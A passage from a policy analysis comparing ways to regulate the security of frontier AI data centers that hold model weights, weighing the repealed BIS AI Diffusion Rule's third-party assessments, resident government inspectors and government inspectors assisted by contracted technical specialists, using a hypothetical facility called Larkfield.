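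The US government came close to using this design for AI data centers abroad. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced AI chips, created a way for trusted foreign data centers to receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their guards, access rules, networks and cybersecurity plan, including how they complied with the relevant NIST standards. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would judge the application together, and applicants had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The rule did not list a private assessor's report among the required information.

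The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a private assessment requirement in January 2025 as part of the much larger AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required data centers to meet the controls associated with FedRAMP High, plus nine more, one of which involves testers trying to get past a building's physical security. A third-party assessment organization (3PAO) had to attest every year that these controls were met, and only a firm that had already assessed a FedRAMP High cloud service could do it. BIS could audit records and facilities, and could revoke the authorization.

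The conditions fixed several of FedRAMP's weaknesses as a standard for model weights. Operators had to treat the weights of advanced models as information whose theft would do severe harm, whether or not any agency used them. They had to store these weights on machines that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to them. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator could only offer access through a narrow, closely reviewed channel. For a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, that would apply to any interface faster than about half a megabit per second. A licensing regulator could copy this requirement almost word for word.

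Under yearly attestation, Larkfield could have opened a hall the week after its 3PAO left and run it for most of a year before an outside assessor saw it. The rule required an operator to notify BIS whenever it failed to meet a condition, but that again relied on self-attestation.

Nobody found out how well the arrangement worked. BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* shows that operators had a year, until January 2026, to meet the FedRAMP requirement. But in May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It left the October 2024 program in place, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework*. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the formal repeal followed in late 2026. Objections to the rule had mostly concerned its limits on how many chips each country could buy, so the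 repeal shows that a security requirement can disappear because of a dispute over another part of the same rule. It isn't evidence that outside assessment was a bad idea.

BIS (2026) presented the newest export rule in November as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials can check within minutes where a company has its headquarters, but the location doesn't show whether the company follows basic security practices, such as closing former employees' accounts.

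The January 2025 rule also shows the risk of borrowing another program's standard. Its conditions referred to "FedRAMP High" and "3PAOs", terms that FedRAMP dropped the following year. Changes to FedRAMP's requirements are a bigger problem. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, FedRAMP no longer requires companies to report incidents that only might have exposed data, and its new definition covers harm to federal customers' data. A compute license that adopted FedRAMP's reporting rules might not require Larkfield to report an intruder who had reached its weights, because the weights aren't an agency's data.

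This design works if officials know enough to challenge a report and can visit the site when they doubt it. Four officials who only read documents would be in much the same position as FedRAMP's reviewers, who spent years asking Microsoft for diagrams. The design also fails if the officials' own agency can't do without the site.

### Direct government inspection

The best reason to use government inspectors at a few dozen sites is that they have access to information private assessors don't. Under the chemical program, the government checked workers against its terrorist watchlist. GAO reports that the program was vetting about 500,000 people when it ended, for roughly $500,000 a year. The department considered this vetting inherently governmental because it relied on databases that companies can't see. The equivalent at a frontier facility would be checking whether an administrator has ties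 to a foreign intelligence service. A private assessor can confirm that Larkfield runs background checks, but can't find out what American intelligence agencies know about someone who passed one.

The other designs could add government vetting as a separate service, but they would find it harder to match a resident inspector's daily presence. The inspector would watch contractors build Larkfield's third hall and could test it before any weights arrived. An engineer worried about the administrator's access could mention it to the inspector in the corridor, much as plant workers bring safety complaints to the NRC's inspectors.

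An inspector who has lunch with Larkfield's security team every day may start to give it the benefit of the doubt. The NRC moves resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most, makes them disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff, and discourages them from attending social events with employees. A compute regulator would need similar rules, probably with a shorter limit, because operators could offer its inspectors far higher salaries than a nuclear plant can. It would also have to protect its inspectors, because two outsiders with permanent access at every frontier facility in the country would be obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service.

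Disputes are a weak point. A contractor that disagrees with DIBCAC has 21 days to appeal in writing to DIBCAC's own quality assurance team. That is quick, but DIBCAC has made mistakes, and people are often slow to overrule their colleagues. Larkfield could eventually go to court, but a judge would have trouble deciding whether its traffic limits would stop a theft.

Using government inspectors doesn't protect a program from suspension, either. The CMMC suspension stopped DIBCAC's assessments too. Direct inspection is the right choice only if Congress funds it permanently and lets the agency pay enough to hire people who understand the chips. Otherwise, inspectors at every site could check the doors, guards and staff lists carefully but have to take the operator's word for everything inside the servers.

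### Government inspectors with private specialists

The regulator could avoid that outcome by hiring specialists for the technical parts. It might station two inspectors at each site and contract with several firms for accelerator experts and skilled intruders. The specialists would work for the regulator, so Larkfield could not choose, pay or dismiss them. They could also keep their industry jobs or move between sites, which matters because a dozen accelerator experts might have to cover the whole country.

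From July 2012, contractors in the chemical program carried out the first technical review of each security plan, a team of government specialists then examined it, and government staff made the decision. The backlog then fell quickly, but the contractors may have had little to do with this, because the department changed its guidance and software in the same period and had kept no data on how long its earlier procedures took.

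At Larkfield, the inspectors would discover that the administrator, acting alone, can copy weights, and the specialist would try to get a harmless file of the same size out of the building. If the file got out, that would end the dispute. If it didn't, Larkfield would have a good case for more time, but probably not for an exemption, because the administrator might also be able to loosen the traffic limits. A specialist from a second firm could repeat the attempt within days. None of the other designs offers such a quick way to settle a technical dispute with evidence from outside the body that made the finding.

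The arrangement is more complicated than the others and could fail in more ways. More people would learn where the weights are and how to reach them. The regulator would still need waiting periods and repeat checks for the specialists. If the specialists' contracts expired in a budget dispute, the inspectors might keep approving systems they don't understand.

Most of all, the design depends on the government's own staff being able to question the people they hire. The FAA had inspectors, engineers and legal authority, and it still lost track of a system that Boeing understood much better. A regulator could guard against this by having its own inspectors repeat a few of the specialists' tests each year without help. If they couldn't, the private firms would in practice be making the decisions, and the government would be paying for 80 inspectors without getting an independent check.
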